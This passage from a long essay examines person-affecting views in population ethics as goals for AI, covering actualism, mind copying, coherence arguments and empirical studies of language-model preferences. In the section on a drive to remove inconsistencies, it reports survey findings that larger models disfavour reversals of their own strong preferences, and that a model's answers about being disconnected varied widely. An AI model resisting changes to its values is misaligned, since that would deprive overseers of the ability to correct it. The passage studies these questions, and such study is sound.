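In one case, an agent can create a happy person called Joy or create no one. If the agent creates Joy, her interests count and creating her is obligatory. If it doesn't, both options are permissible. Spencer accepts the result that the agent has a duty to create Joy only if it creates her, and so can never violate this duty.

He rejects the corresponding result for miserable people. Suppose the agent must create either Misery, whose life will be bad, or Moremisery, whose life will be worse. Strong actualism implies that whichever one it creates, it should have created the other. If it creates Misery, creating Moremisery would have been better for Misery, and the interests of Moremisery, who is not actual, do not count. The same reasoning applies in reverse if it creates Moremisery.

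This would be a practical problem for an AI that predicts its own choices. Suppose that it gives each possible person a weight equal to the probability that they will exist. Misery would have welfare −50, Moremisery would have welfare −100, and the AI thinks it will create Misery with probability *q*. The two options then have these values:

- creating Misery: −50*q*
- creating Moremisery: −100(1 − *q*)

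The more confident the AI becomes that it will create Misery, the worse that option looks. The values are equal at *q* = 2/3. If the AI moves towards whichever option looks better, it ends up there, with a one-in-three chance of creating the more miserable person. Spencer notes that decision theory has similar cases, in which an option looks best only while the agent is confident that it won't choose it.

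He proposes stable actualism instead. If any options are best from the perspectives of both the actual world and the world where the agent chooses them, only those options are permissible. In the case of the two miserable people, neither option passes this test. One way to complete the theory is to choose the option with the least regret. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option, judged by the people who would exist if the agent chose it. Creating Misery has a regret of 50 and creating Moremisery 100, so the agent should create Misery. Regret here equals harm on the harm-minimization view.

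When the people it could create would be happy, the AI can settle on a choice, but that choice may depend on what it first expects to do. Suppose it must create either Amy, with welfare 1, or Bobby, with welfare 100, and thinks it will create Bobby with probability *p*. Creating Bobby is worth 100*p*, and creating Amy is worth 1 − *p*. Bobby is the better choice if *p* is above 1/101, so the AI will create Amy only if it starts out at least about 99% confident that it will.

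The choice about the ten births is less one-sided, because either option looks right once the AI expects to choose it. Suppose the AI can either allow the births and share the resources equally, or prevent them and give everything to the first ten people. If *p* is the probability that it will allow the births, allowing them is worth 22.4 + 22.4*p* and preventing them is worth 31.6. The AI will lean towards allowing them if *p* starts above about 41%, and towards preventing them if *p* starts lower.

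The philosopher Krister Bykvist argues that theories like this guide action poorly, because an agent must know what it will do before it can work out what it may do. Spencer replies that deliberation can still rule out every option that would be wrong if chosen, and the agent can then pick arbitrarily from the rest. This seems a reasonable answer for a person deciding whether to create Joy. But an AI needs some procedure for picking, and in the case of the ten births, that procedure would determine whether ten people ever exist.

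### Who is on the list once minds can be copied

An AI with a fixed list also needs to know who counts as the same person later. Thornley raises this problem with an imaginary case of fission, in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, both have Anna's psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues into each of them. Copying a mind that runs on a computer would raise the same problem.

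Suppose Anna is on the list. Without the split, her life will have welfare 80. With it, she will have welfare 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty will each have welfare 100 afterwards. If neither of them is on the list, the AI must refuse the split, because 70 is less than 80. But it seems better for Anna to split. If only Lefty survived, Anna would keep everything that could matter in survival and would have a better life overall. Righty's survival does not seem to make this worse for her. Putting only Lefty on the list would be arbitrary, because the two halves of Anna's brain could be identical in every relevant way.

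Another possibility is to give each of them half weight. Thornley tests this with two further ways of splitting Anna.

| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Total with half weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

With half weights, the AI refuses both splits. But Anna and Lefty together would have 100 in Split B, so by the earlier reasoning Split B seems better for Anna than no split. Righty's survival doesn't make it worse. Split C seems better for her than Split B, since it is more equal and has more total welfare. If so, Split C is better for Anna than no split, and an AI that refuses it is not doing what is best for the person on its list.

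That leaves giving both of them full weight. If the AI adds up welfare, it must then turn people with wonderful lives into vast numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living, which Thornley calls Repugnant Fission. In the example with 100 units, the total welfare of the ten people on the list is 31.6 if nobody makes copies. If the AI turns them into a thousand copies with a tenth of a unit each, the total is 316. The AI now treats copies just as a total utilitarian would, while ordinary newcomers still get nothing. The people on the list would also have reason to compete. If Anna became 91 copies and the other nine people stayed as they were, an equal split would give her copies 91 of the 100 units.

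Counting only existing people would also no longer keep the AI from sacrificing the present for the far future. Thornley imagines people who reproduce by splitting, so that everyone in the distant future is a continuation of someone alive today. If all these successors count, an AI that maximizes expected total welfare could make everyone's present life barely worth living in exchange for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long and populous future. Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that this gamble is in the interests of the people who make the sacrifice, because the successors continue their lives. Thornley finds that little comfort when the sacrifice is so great and the benefit so unlikely.

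Thornley also has some sympathy for a shorter argument, which is that questions about personal identity can only be settled by stipulation, and our obligations can't depend on a stipulation. An AI with a fixed list would still need such a stipulation, and not only for copies. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, a cryonically frozen person has no current preferences, so an AI that counts only current preferences could ignore them completely. If it fixed its list while they were frozen, it might keep ignoring them after they revived.

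The difficulty may extend to ordinary survival. In *Person-moment affecting views*, Grace (2018) considers what happens to person-affecting views if there is no fact, beyond the physical facts, about whether Alice and some later being are the same person. There might then be only moments of people's lives, connected in various ways. Making Anna happy three seconds from now would mean creating a happy moment instead of a different, sad one, and neither moment could benefit from existing in place of the other. An AI could still act on what Anna now wants for later moments, and most people want to go on living and to have good lives. But if the AI fixed today which moments count, it would keep acting on what she wants today even if she later changed her mind.

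## Whether advanced AI systems become coherent

The presentist AI in the last section had a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, and it rewrote its goal because the rewrite ranked higher than keeping the goal. Shah's agent, which is neutral about creating Alice but wants her to be happy if she exists, has no consistent ranking. It could stay that way unless something pushed it towards coherence. Many people in AI safety have expected such a push, because they think capable AI systems will come to behave like expected utility maximizers.

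### The argument from exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version of the argument, which Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it worse off for certain.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
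3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

The conclusion concerns only behaviour. An AI could satisfy it without calculating a single expected utility.

Early versions of the argument relied on self-repair. An AI is code, so it can change itself more easily than a person can, and if it noticed that its preferences were costing it money, it would have a reason to fix them. Bales isn't sure we should expect this, and looks instead at how people will build such systems. Developers will work hard to make them competent, keep only the most capable ones, and use AI to help train the next generation. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these practices should make exploitable preferences rarer, even if no AI ever examines its own. Which process is at work matters for a person-affecting view, because an AI that repairs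 itself chooses which of its judgments to give up, whereas training changes only the behaviour that affects how well the system does in training.

Shah, who devised the trades with Alice, argued in 2018 that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace replied in 2021 with a claim weaker than entailment, in an essay titled "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior" (listed under AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*). Grace allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose out. A force can also be too weak to overcome whatever opposes it, so Grace's claim could be true even if no AI ever became fully coherent.

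### Which steps Thornley and Bales reject

Thornley rejects the first step. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will sometimes choose a worse strategy over a better one unless it acts like an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms about preferences to a utility function, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates the axioms will choose worse strategies. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

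Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses. One is that an agent with incomplete preferences won't protect itself with a rule like Petersen's. The other axioms are affected too, because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If nothing forces an AI to have complete preferences, these arguments don't force it to satisfy the other axioms either. (Gustafsson argues against strict cycles separately, before he turns to completeness.)

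Some critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. There are results showing that an agent must have a certain kind of consistency to avoid a certain kind of loss, and it seems fair to call these coherence theorems. But Thornley can accept this and still deny that any of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility. An AI could drop its strict preference cycles and still leave the worlds with and without Alice unranked.

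Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour. His own objection to the first step is about continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. Suppose an AI cares about new people but gives absolute priority to existing people. It would give up all but one of a billion happy new lives to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance that an existing person loses one unit of welfare. This violates continuity, and the AI gives up a great deal for very little, but it doesn't suffer a certain loss. Strictly speaking, the view isn't person-affecting, because it treats an extra happy person as an improvement when nobody else is affected. But it would protect existing people almost completely, and the risk of exploitation gives the AI no reason to abandon it.

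Bales mainly disagrees with the second step. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Either these cycles do companies little harm or majority voting has benefits that make up for it. There is also some evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed view of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales doesn't treat these comparisons as decisive, but they make it less obvious that greater capability brings greater coherence.

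Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. Effort spent making an AI's preferences coherent could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, where it may have more to lose. Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable unless the AI describes the world quite coarsely. And if an AI with cyclic preferences builds a successor with transitive ones, the successor will sometimes act against the AI's current preferences. In Huemer's three worlds, for example, such an AI prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle.

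| Judgment reversed | Successor's ranking, best first | View that gives this ranking | What the present AI would object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over Z | Z, A+, A | Total view | The successor would replace A with Z |
| Z over A+ | A+, A, Z | Presentism before the births | The successor would replace Z with A+ |
| A+ over A | A, Z, A+ | Harm minimization, with all three available | The successor would replace A+ with A |

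The AI has a reason to object to every possible successor, at least if it cares about the outcome and not about which system brings it about. It might still accept one to avoid larger losses, but it can't regard any of these repairs as pure gain.

Bales also doubts that the conclusion would be very informative, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history. His final position is close to Grace's. He claims that the threat of exploitation will push AI towards coherence, particularly in situations that the AI is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

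### Who would offer the trades

An AI loses nothing from exploitation that remains hypothetical. The possibility of exploitation may still show, as Gustafsson argues, that the AI's preferences are irrational, but a prediction about whether the AI will become coherent has to depend on which trades it will actually face.

To carry out Shah's trades, an exploiter would need to know that the AI is neutral about new people, control whether Alice comes into existence and how well her life goes, and make all three offers before she exists. Very few people could do this, though a clinic that stores embryos or a company that runs digital minds might be able to. Even they would probably find it easier to lie to the AI or threaten it. As Bales points out, people usually take advantage of one another through fraud, force or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against any of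 these.

The amounts in the original example are also small. At 98 cents a round, the AI would need 1,021 rounds to lose $1,000, and an AI with any memory could notice the pattern long before then. Larger populations, like those in Huemer's worlds, could make a single round much more expensive, but hardly anyone is in a position to offer such trades.

An AI could also go through the cycle without an exploiter. Suppose it is planning a colony of digital minds. It first chooses cheap hardware that will give them slightly happy lives, because this costs slightly less than leaving the site empty. Then it pays for better hardware, since the minds are going to exist and would be happier with it. Later it cancels the colony because somebody offers a small sum for the site. Bales agrees that losses like this can happen by accident, but thinks they justify only a limited immunity to exploitation.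 This AI could protect itself without changing its view on whether creating happy people is good. Before cancelling anything, it could check whether the whole sequence would be worse than having done nothing.

Training seems unlikely to remove the cycle either. An AI might act most like an expected-utility maximizer in situations that resemble its training, and writing software or answering customers' questions rarely involves deciding who will exist. An AI could therefore become very consistent about money while its judgments about populations remain cyclic. This would change if it gained control over how many minds to create, because it would then face such choices often, but by then it would already be acting on its person-affecting view.

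### Consistent answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models answer questions as if they had a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they pooled the answers from both orders of the options.

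To look for cycles, they picked sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, or the reverse. The rate fell as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for a model that chose by tossing a coin. Translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors or placing the questions in the middle of a programming task made little difference to the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

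This is good evidence that large models give consistent answers to a broad range of questions, but it shows little about the particular triples that cause trouble for person-affecting views. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500. If a hundred of these triples were like Alice's, and the model's answers were cyclic in all of them, those hundred would be only about one in 200,000 of all the triples.

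Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility model to the answers, and its predictions improved as the language models got larger. The model gives each outcome *x* a mean utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The spreads allow for inconsistent answers, but they can also make neutrality about new people look like noise. Suppose a language model always prefers very happy Alice to slightly happy Alice, but is equally likely to choose either option when one of them is never creating her. By Broome's argument, no ranking with ties fits these answers. But the utility model fits them almost perfectly if slightly happy Alice has mean 0, no Alice has mean 0.5 and very happy Alice has mean 1, with a spread of 10 for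 no Alice and 0.1 for the other two.

| Preference | Neutral language model | Fitted utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly happy Alice over no Alice | 50% | 48% |
| Very happy Alice over no Alice | 50% | 52% |
| Very happy Alice over slightly happy Alice | 100% | Almost 100% |

A good fit therefore doesn't show that a language model has given up neutrality.

The evidence for completeness is less direct. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more confidently between outcomes. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome was listed first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Treating these answers as a 50–50 split improved the utility model's predictions, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models were expressing indifference. But a model that couldn't rank the two outcomes might answer the same way, since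 it too would have to pick a letter. Adding a cent to one outcome, as in the earlier examples, could help to show whether a model is indifferent or can't rank the outcomes.

Some of the questions were about numbers of lives. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the total view counts equal welfare equally wherever people live. For a given group, the utility of *N* units, such as lives or years of healthy life, was often close to

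*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln(*N*) + *b*.

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A model that followed the curve when choosing between gambles would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and having equal chances of saving 10 or 1,000. An agent that maximized expected total welfare would prefer the gamble, which saves 505 people on average. But the fitted utilities depend on how reliably the model picks one option over another, so the curve could also mean that the model distinguishes 10 from 100 more reliably than 910 from 1,000.

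None of these comparisons separates creating a person from saving one, so they can't show whether a model has a person-affecting view. Asking about two options at a time also wouldn't show which person-affecting view a model has. In Alice's case, Shah's simple intuition, necessitarianism, actualism and harm minimization agree on every pair of options and differ only when all three are available. A test would need to present all three options, then remove one and see whether the model's answers changed.

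### Consistent action

A model can give consistent answers without acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but it still leaves a large share of the choices unexplained, and the models were only describing what they would do.

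In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open-ended choices that maximized its utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Developers can apparently change a model's stated preferences without making its choices more consistent with them.

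Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer tasks and asked whether models make the same mistakes each time. They ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. They use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding task has one test, which the model's code either passes (1) or fails (0).

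| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model that passes 90% of the time is the most reliable of the three, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures don't follow a consistent pattern. So a model with high error-incoherence doesn't necessarily behave erratically overall.

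Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain part of this, but longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

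The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

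These results count against the idea that capable AI will automatically act like a consistent optimizer. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But random variation is different from cyclic preferences. An AI that always accepts Shah's three trades has no variance, while an AI with a coherent goal can still make random mistakes in pursuing it. Measuring bias also requires a right answer, and people disagree about what that is in population ethics.

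Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't go back and try again after an action such as creating a person. Hägele and colleagues also worry about developers training a model on the wrong objective. As the model improves, its other errors shrink, leaving the error that comes from the objective itself. If that objective were a person-affecting rule whose verdicts depend on which options are available, a more capable AI might follow the rule more faithfully.

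### A drive to remove inconsistencies

The self-repair argument applies only to an AI that notices when its preferences conflict and tries to change them. Consistent answers and actions are not enough, because training could make an AI's preferences consistent without giving it any tendency to repair conflicts. An AI could also have many inconsistent preferences and keep trying to fix them.

In 2024, researchers tested language models for two conditions that might lead future models to abandon the goals their developers intended: a tendency to step back from a task and reconsider its priority, and unstable preferences. In these preliminary tests, both increased with scale and capability. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models scaled, and in 2026 Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as tasks got longer. These findings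 can all be true, since a model's pooled answers to short questions can form a stable ranking even if its behaviour varies a lot from one long task to the next. Hägele and colleagues saw some of this variation when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected and got a different answer in nearly every sample.

The closest measurement of a drive for self-repair suggests the opposite tendency. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare various outcomes with futures in which one of the model's own preferences between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rate a future lower when the reversed preference was strong. These were only answers to survey questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show that present models resist changes to their values. But removing a cycle means giving up at least one preference, and if future models acted on these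 answers, they would be reluctant to give up the strong ones. Someone with person-affecting intuitions may feel strongly about all three judgments in Huemer's cycle.

A more direct test would show a model three of its own answers that form a cycle and let it revise any of them. If it did, the experimenters could check whether it kept to the revision in later tasks without a reminder of the conflict, and which judgment it had given up. In Huemer's case, the model would move to the total view's ranking only if it reversed its preference for A over Z.

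## The premises needed to get from coherence to the total view

An AI that removed every cycle from its preferences could still rank populations in many ways. The table below applies four utility functions to Huemer's worlds: A (a million people at welfare level 100), A+ (the same million at 101 and 99 million others at 1) and Z (all hundred million at 3).

| Utility function | A | A+ | Z | Choice |
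|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 million | 200 million | 300 million | Z |
| Average welfare | 100 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Total above a critical level of 3 | 97 million | −100 million | 0 | A |
| Total welfare of the original million | 100 million | 101 million | 3 million | A+ |

Each function gives every world a single number. An agent that maximizes the expected value of any one of them satisfies all four axioms, and nobody can money-pump it. The functions depend only on who exists and how well their lives go, not on the agent's history or its menu of options. An argument from coherence to the total view therefore needs further premises to exclude the other three functions.

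### Francis's argument

Tomi Francis's argument against neutrality doesn't assume the total view. With numbers, its three worlds are as follows.

| World | One hundred existing people | Ten billion other people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | do not exist |
| Q | 41 | 41 |
| R | 40 | 100 |

The argument has four premises:

1. Q is better than P, because the existing people are better off and all the newcomers have good lives.
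2. R is better than Q, because a hundred people lose 1 unit each while ten billion gain 59 each.
3. Betterness is transitive.
4. How two worlds compare doesn't depend on which other worlds are available.

It follows that R is better than P, so adding the ten billion happy people is good.

A person-affecting theorist can reject any of the four premises. An agent with a critical level of 150 rejects the first, because each newcomer with welfare 41 counts as −109. It ranks P above R, but it gives up neutrality, since it thinks creating people with welfare 100 makes the world worse. An agent with an unlimited range of critical levels can keep neutrality by leaving P and Q unranked, but its ranking is then incomplete.

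A fixed-date presentist rejects the second premise. It counts only the original hundred people, so it values P at 4,000, Q at 4,100 and R at 4,000. It ranks P and R equally, as neutrality requires, but it prefers Q to R, which means choosing one extra unit for each of a hundred people over 59 extra units for each of ten billion.

Shah's agent, which judges each pair separately, accepts the first two premises and rejects transitivity.

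Harm minimizers reject the fourth premise. In pairwise choices, they choose Q over P and R over Q. When all three are available, choosing Q does 590 billion units of harm, while choosing P or R does 100 units, so harm minimizers may choose either P or R. But the newcomers in Q live as well as everyone else, and "harm" means only that they could have had more. This seems a weak reason to allow P, where the existing people are worse off than in Q and nobody else exists.

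An agent with one fixed ranking of populations can't reject the third or fourth premise. To avoid the total view, it has to deny the first premise (for example, by setting a high critical level) or the second (for example, by giving some people's welfare more weight than others'). The formal theorems depend on the same two issues.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument from expected utility to utilitarianism in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarizes it, if all individuals and a social planner have expected-utility preferences, and the planner satisfies the Pareto principle, then the planner's ranking must be utilitarian. The Pareto principle requires the planner to follow any preference that everyone shares.

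A two-person example by Roger Myerson helps to explain why the planner ends up adding. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, use it to discuss fairness. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of welfare 1 or 0. In one lottery they win or lose together, while in the other exactly one of them wins. If only each person's own chances matter, the lotteries are equally good. Writing *u*(Ann's welfare, Bob's welfare) for the planner's utility, we get

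½*u*(1, 1) + ½*u*(0, 0) = ½*u*(1, 0) + ½*u*(0, 1),

and therefore

*u*(1, 1) − *u*(0, 1) = *u*(1, 0) − *u*(0, 0).

A unit for Ann is worth the same whether or not Bob has one, so the planner can value the two separately and add the results. Egalitarians can object that the first lottery is better because it never leaves one person worse off than the other.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed set of people, and it allows the planner to give them different weights. It therefore doesn't settle whether to create anyone, or whether a new person should count as much as someone who is already alive.

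### Theorems for changing populations

Later work extends the approach to populations that vary. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) survey axioms for utilitarian principles, including principles for uncertain outcomes and for populations of different sizes. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas show that a result similar to Harsanyi's holds without the continuity and completeness axioms, provided that a person's utility can be a list of numbers instead of a single number.

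Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber don't assume expected-utility theory at all. They assume that the ranking is transitive and satisfies six axioms, which in words are roughly as follows:

1. The ranking compares any two certain outcomes, even if they contain different numbers of people.
2. Two outcomes with the same number of people at the same welfare levels are equally good, whoever those people are. This is anonymity.
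3. For a fixed set of people, the ranking changes continuously with their welfare.
4. In at least one case, adding a person at some welfare level of zero or above leaves the value of the outcome unchanged.
5. If a lottery gives an outcome at least as good as another's in every possible state, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better in some state, it is better overall.
6. If a lottery gives people who are certain to exist better prospects and doesn't affect anyone else, it is better.

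"Better prospects" in the sixth axiom means that, after we match equally likely states in the two lotteries in the same way for everyone, each person who is certain to exist does at least as well in the better one, and someone does better.

This axiom excludes the average view. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) shows this with an example in which a coin toss decides whether Ann exists, and her welfare if she exists is the same in both lotteries.

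| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 9 |
| Tails | Bob 7 | Bob 1 |

Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 in the first lottery and an even chance of 1 or 9 in the second. The second is better for him and makes no difference to Ann. But the expected average is 4 in the first lottery and 3 in the second, because Bob's 9 comes when Ann also exists and lowers the average. An agent that maximizes the expected average would choose the first, against the interests of the only person affected. That agent would still be coherent, so we need the sixth axiom to exclude it.

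The proof first shows that people unaffected by a choice can't change which option is better. Suppose *u* and *v* are two plans for Bob and Carol, and *u* is better if Ann also exists but *v* is better if she doesn't. Again, a coin toss decides whether she exists.

| Lottery | Heads, with Ann | Tails, without Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u* | *u* |
| 2 | *v* | *u* |
| 3 | *u* | *v* |

By the fifth axiom, lottery 1 is better than lottery 2, because it is better on heads and the same on tails. Similarly, lottery 3 is better than lottery 1, because it is better on tails. Lottery 3 is therefore better than lottery 2. But both give Bob and Carol an even chance of each plan, and neither affects Ann, so by the sixth axiom they are equally good. The assumption about Ann thus leads to a contradiction. Gustafsson and colleagues apply the same pattern of argument to plans that involve different people.

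A theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson then gives the value of a certain outcome as

Σ (φ(welfare) − φ(*c*)), summed over everyone who exists.

Here φ is an increasing function and *c* is a critical level. To extend the formula to risk, the proof adds people at level *c* to a state, which doesn't change the sum, until the same individuals exist whichever way the coin lands. It then exchanges their welfare between heads and tails, and the sixth axiom makes each exchange neutral. Eventually, everything of value is in a single state, where the formula adds it up. The value of a lottery is therefore the expected value of this sum, even though Gustafsson and colleagues never assumed that society maximizes an expectation.

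### What fixes the critical level at zero

The theorem allows any increasing φ and any *c*, while the total view needs φ to be a straight line and *c* to be zero.

A curved φ can give priority to people who are worse off. For example, someone who is certain to exist might get either welfare 40 for sure or an even chance of 100 or 4. If φ is the square root, the formula ranks the sure 40 higher, because √40 is about 6.3 and the average of √100 and √4 is 6, even though the gamble has a higher expected welfare of 52. φ has to be a straight line if we add the premise that higher expected welfare is better for a person, and that society should prefer what is better for the only person affected. This premise concerns people who exist in any case, so person-affecting theorists can accept it.

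The premise that fixes *c* is harder for them to accept. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) derives a version of the veil of ignorance, which roughly means judging worlds as a self-interested person would if they didn't know who they were. These judgments depend on what a chance of never existing is worth to someone, which Thomas calls "the risky existential question".

Suppose there are a hundred million possible people and you are equally likely to be any of them. In A, you have a 1% chance of existing with welfare 100. If you give non-existence a value of *c*, A is worth 1 + 0.99*c* to you, A+ is worth 2 and Z is worth 3.

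| How you treat non-existence | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Count it as 3 | 3.97 | 2 | 3 |
| Consider only the cases where you exist | 100 | 2 | 3 |

These answers match the rankings of the total view, a critical level of 3 and the average view. Once *c* is above about 2.02, Z is no longer the best choice. If you knew you were one of the original million, you would value the worlds at 100, 101 and 3 and choose A+.

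Many person-affecting theorists would refuse to give non-existence any value, since they hold that existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing. Thomas considers several ways to answer the question on that assumption and finds problems with all of them. He thinks it quite plausible that neutrality requires departing further from the principles that support the veil.

Jacob Nebel has a more direct argument that could determine the critical level. His Probable Addition Principle holds that it is better for someone to receive an extra chance of existing with a life worth living. If φ is a straight line, raising the chance that Alice exists at welfare *w* by *p* changes the value of the lottery by *p*(*w* − *c*). For this to be an improvement at every *w* above zero, *c* can't be positive. A matching principle about lives not worth living would rule out a negative *c*,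 leaving a critical level of zero.

But someone who agrees with Narveson that existence is no benefit will reject the principle. In the PhilPeople abstract of a 2023 paper, Francis calls the principle the most controversial premise in Nebel's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion and describes another argument that doesn't use it. Expected-utility theory can't resolve this dispute, because it takes the utility of each outcome as given, including that of the outcome in which Alice never exists.

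### Goals that name particular people

Anonymity rules out the last row of the opening table. Economists commonly assume it, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) includes it among the standard axioms as a condition of procedural impartiality.

Suppose an AI maximizes the expected total welfare of the original million people. It assigns a value of 100 million to World A, where each of them has welfare 100, and zero to a world with a different million people, each also at 100. Anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good, so the AI violates anonymity. It still satisfies every axiom of expected-utility theory, because those axioms don't restrict what utility measures.

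This AI also violates the sixth axiom above, because it is indifferent to benefits for newcomers who are certain to exist. But an AI that gives each newcomer's welfare a fixed weight of 0.4 violates only anonymity, so the other five axioms can't exclude it. It values A at 100 million, A+ at 140.6 million and Z at 121.8 million, so it also chooses A+. It counts each happy newcomer as a small improvement, so it isn't neutral, but it permanently favours the original million people.

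Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, argues for anonymity without simply assuming impartiality. The argument starts from the Non-Identity Principle, that adding a better life is better than adding a different person with a worse life, whoever else exists. If the slightest improvement to either of two equally good lives would make it the better one to add, then adding one must be exactly as good as adding the other. We can therefore replace each person in a population with someone else at the same welfare level, one at a time, without making the population better or worse. By transitivity, the first and last populations are equally good. If they share some members, we can compare each of them with a third population that shares no members with either.

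The result is awkward for wide views because a coherent agent with a fixed ranking of populations can't follow the Non-Identity Principle, ranking Bobby at 100 above Amy at 1, and still give existing people priority. Parfit described a Two-Tier View on which replacing someone with a happier person is an improvement, but matters less than making the original person happier by the same amount. This view satisfies the Non-Identity Principle and violates anonymity, but its comparisons are either cyclic or dependent on the available options.

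Someone who takes a narrow view can reject the Non-Identity Principle, but Francis argues that this is harder than it looks.

| World | Adam | Steve | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | does not exist |
| B | 60 | does not exist | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | does not exist |

C seems better than B, because Adam is better off and Steve has a better life than Eve would have had. A and C seem equally good, since they contain the same two people with their welfare levels swapped. So A is better than B, as the Non-Identity Principle requires, although they differ only in that Steve exists at 80 instead of Eve at 40.

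A fixed-date presentist that counts only Adam agrees that C is better than B but denies that A and C are equally good, because Adam has 60 in one and 80 in the other. It must therefore favour Adam over Steve even when both will exist. Francis considers impartiality between people who exist in both worlds the uncontroversial part of anonymity, so this is a serious moral objection, though not a failure of coherence. Francis mentions another response for those who find anonymity incredible, which is to give up transitivity or let comparisons depend on the available options.

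### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

None of this shows that the total view is free of problems. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems to the effect that no complete ordering of populations can satisfy all of certain strong intuitions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one on which every such ordering has at least one of six unwelcome implications, stated here informally:

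- The Repugnant Conclusion is true.
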